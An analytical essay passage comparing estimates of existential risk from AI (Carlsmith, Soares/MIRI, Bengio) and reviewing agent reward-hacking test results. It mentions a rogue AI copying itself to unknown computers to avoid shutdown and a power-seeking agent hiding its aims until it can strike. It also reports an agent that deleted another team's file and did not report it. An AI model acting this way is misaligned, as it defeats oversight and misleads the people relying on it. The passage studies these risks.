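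MIRI is right about bodies, but its point about repeated contests is less convincing. People could fail against rats for thousands of years and keep trying because rats had no way to stop them. A rogue AI that failed once might be switched off before it could try again, unless it had already copied itself to computers that nobody knew about. Carlsmith notes another gap in arguments from animals. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans dominate other species through accumulated technology and culture as well as intelligence. An AI system could draw on human technology from the start, but many of its plans would still require laboratories, factories and workers, and getting them would take time and might attract attention.

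Cegłowski also mentions a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met but did little except play video games. If intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with unambitious ones. MIRI accepts this and hopes that researchers will learn to build systems that do a limited task and then stop. But it doubts that companies will do so by default, because a system that solves more problems earns more money, and telling a machine to maximize something is simpler than defining "enough". This answers the roommate example well, since no company would keep paying for an AI system that did nothing.

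Another of Cegłowski's arguments supports Bengio's position. Cegłowski says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of designing a superintelligent system whose values stay fixed as it rewrites itself. If he is right, people should expect misaligned systems, which are the danger in Claim 2.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise in his argument from feasibility to "existential catastrophe", an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The argument covers the period up to 2070.

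| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than safe ones, yet still attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
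| This will grow until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Feasibility, the first premise, is only one of the six factors in Carlsmith's estimate. The agents need to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, so they do not have to be superintelligent. Someone who was certain of the first premise and accepted Carlsmith's other figures would put the risk at 7.9 per cent. Bengio's five steps, even if they are all sound, would therefore add less than three percentage points to Carlsmith's estimate.

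The third and fifth premises lower Carlsmith's overall estimate the most. He gives the third 40 per cent because developers might find it fairly easy to train out the desire for power, at least if they keep some control over what a system can do after its release. Testing should also reveal many problems, and companies face lawsuits and public anger if they release something dangerous. He gives the fifth 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from ending human control. Smaller disasters might lead governments to pass laws, recall products and sign treaties, as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors.

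Carlsmith regards the figures as imprecise. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Using the lowest and highest values he found plausible gave a range of about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He also left out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, so his total does not cover Bengio's simplest scenario. Bengio's poll covers malicious instructions and dangerous accidents separately. Its last statement, D, is that existing defences would prevent a catastrophe. This is the closest Bengio's writing comes to the missing step about a defended world, although "existing" seems to exclude the AI defences his critics have in mind. In the example given with the formula, D had a probability of 90 per cent and the risk was 2.3 per cent. Lowering D to 50 per cent and changing nothing else raises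 the risk fivefold, to 11.5 per cent, whereas certainty about feasibility only doubled it.

### MIRI's estimate

MIRI expects human extinction because it thinks that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one with the wrong goals would be "lethally dangerous". In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), MIRI's Nate Soares applied this view to a shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, taken from Carlsmith's appendix.

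| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree least about feasibility. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for the first premise alone, his total would rise from 4.6 per cent to 6 per cent. Almost all of the gap between their totals comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues similarly found that the podcast guests' disputes about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values.

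Soares gives two reasons for expecting no recovery. He thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there would probably be no large but survivable warning. He also thinks people would waste such a warning. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, which cost many trillions of dollars. In 2021 he bet that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents had changed policy a great deal. He can also imagine an AI disaster that killed 50 million people leading to bans on research and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters.

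The two examples suggest that a disaster is a more effective warning when people agree on what caused it. Nobody doubted that a reactor caused the Chernobyl disaster, while scientists still argue about how the pandemic began. A rogue AI that hid its part in a disaster might therefore provoke little response, even if the damage was enormous.

### Why multiplying steps can mislead

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's method. If people divide an argument into n steps and try to sound reasonably uncertain about each, they will tend to choose probabilities near one half, and the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the argument is about. That is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six.

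Part of the trouble is correlation. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. In a competent world, each of three bad steps has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and in an incompetent one, each has a 90 per cent chance. On average each step has a 50 per cent chance, so careless multiplication gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is

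(0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2,

which is 36.5 per cent. If the first bad step happens, the world is probably incompetent, so the chance of the second rises to 82 per cent, and the chance of the third, given the first two, to 89 per cent. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to take the earlier premises into account, but he admits that it is hard to imagine fully what the world would be like if they had all come true. Bengio's FAQ suggests a partial remedy, which is to calculate the risk under many different sets of assumptions and then average the results.

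Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions also gives the chance of only one route to a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. If three independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, though he thinks the routes he left out add little to the risk from power-seeking AI.

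The same trick can make survival look unlikely. Soares imagines an argument that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three, for instance if researchers were careless but alignment was easy. He adds that some predictions do require several separate things to happen, and that listing them is then the right method. He thinks a catastrophe requires at least that powerful AI arrives, alignment is difficult and people fail to cope.

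Soares is right about the bias, but judging by his own figures, it seems to explain little of the disagreement. His estimate was 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with all six of Carlsmith's, a drop of eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith are more than 70 points apart.

### How well today's models behave

The premise about how hard it is to build safe systems is easier to investigate than the others, because researchers can already test how AI agents behave. Many tests check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models did this across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test material private so that models aren't trained on it.

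Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios involve 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

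| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results are mildly encouraging about alignment. The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of training capable agents. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute similarly found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability and probably came from how developers had trained it, CyberScoop reports. If so, developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train models.

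But when many organisations can build powerful systems, the least careful ones matter most. Two models from large companies cheated in more than half of their runs. Even an agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time would cheat 8,000 times in a million equally tempting tasks. Cheating rates also vary with the test. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When researchers challenged them about it afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

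Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than seizing power, and the link between them depends on whether behaviour learned in one situation carries over to others. Cawley (2026) draws this link in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An Anthropic study from August 2026 supports it. InternetUA reports that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Rewarding a model for cheating on a programming exercise may therefore also affect how it behaves on other tasks.

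A system that behaves well on ordinary tasks may behave less well when it could gain a great deal by misbehaving. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned agent with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because an open attempt to gain power would not yet be worth the risk of discovery. Such an agent would score as well on a cheating test as a safe one. Low cheating rates are therefore better evidence against careless accidents than against a system that is waiting for a better opportunity.
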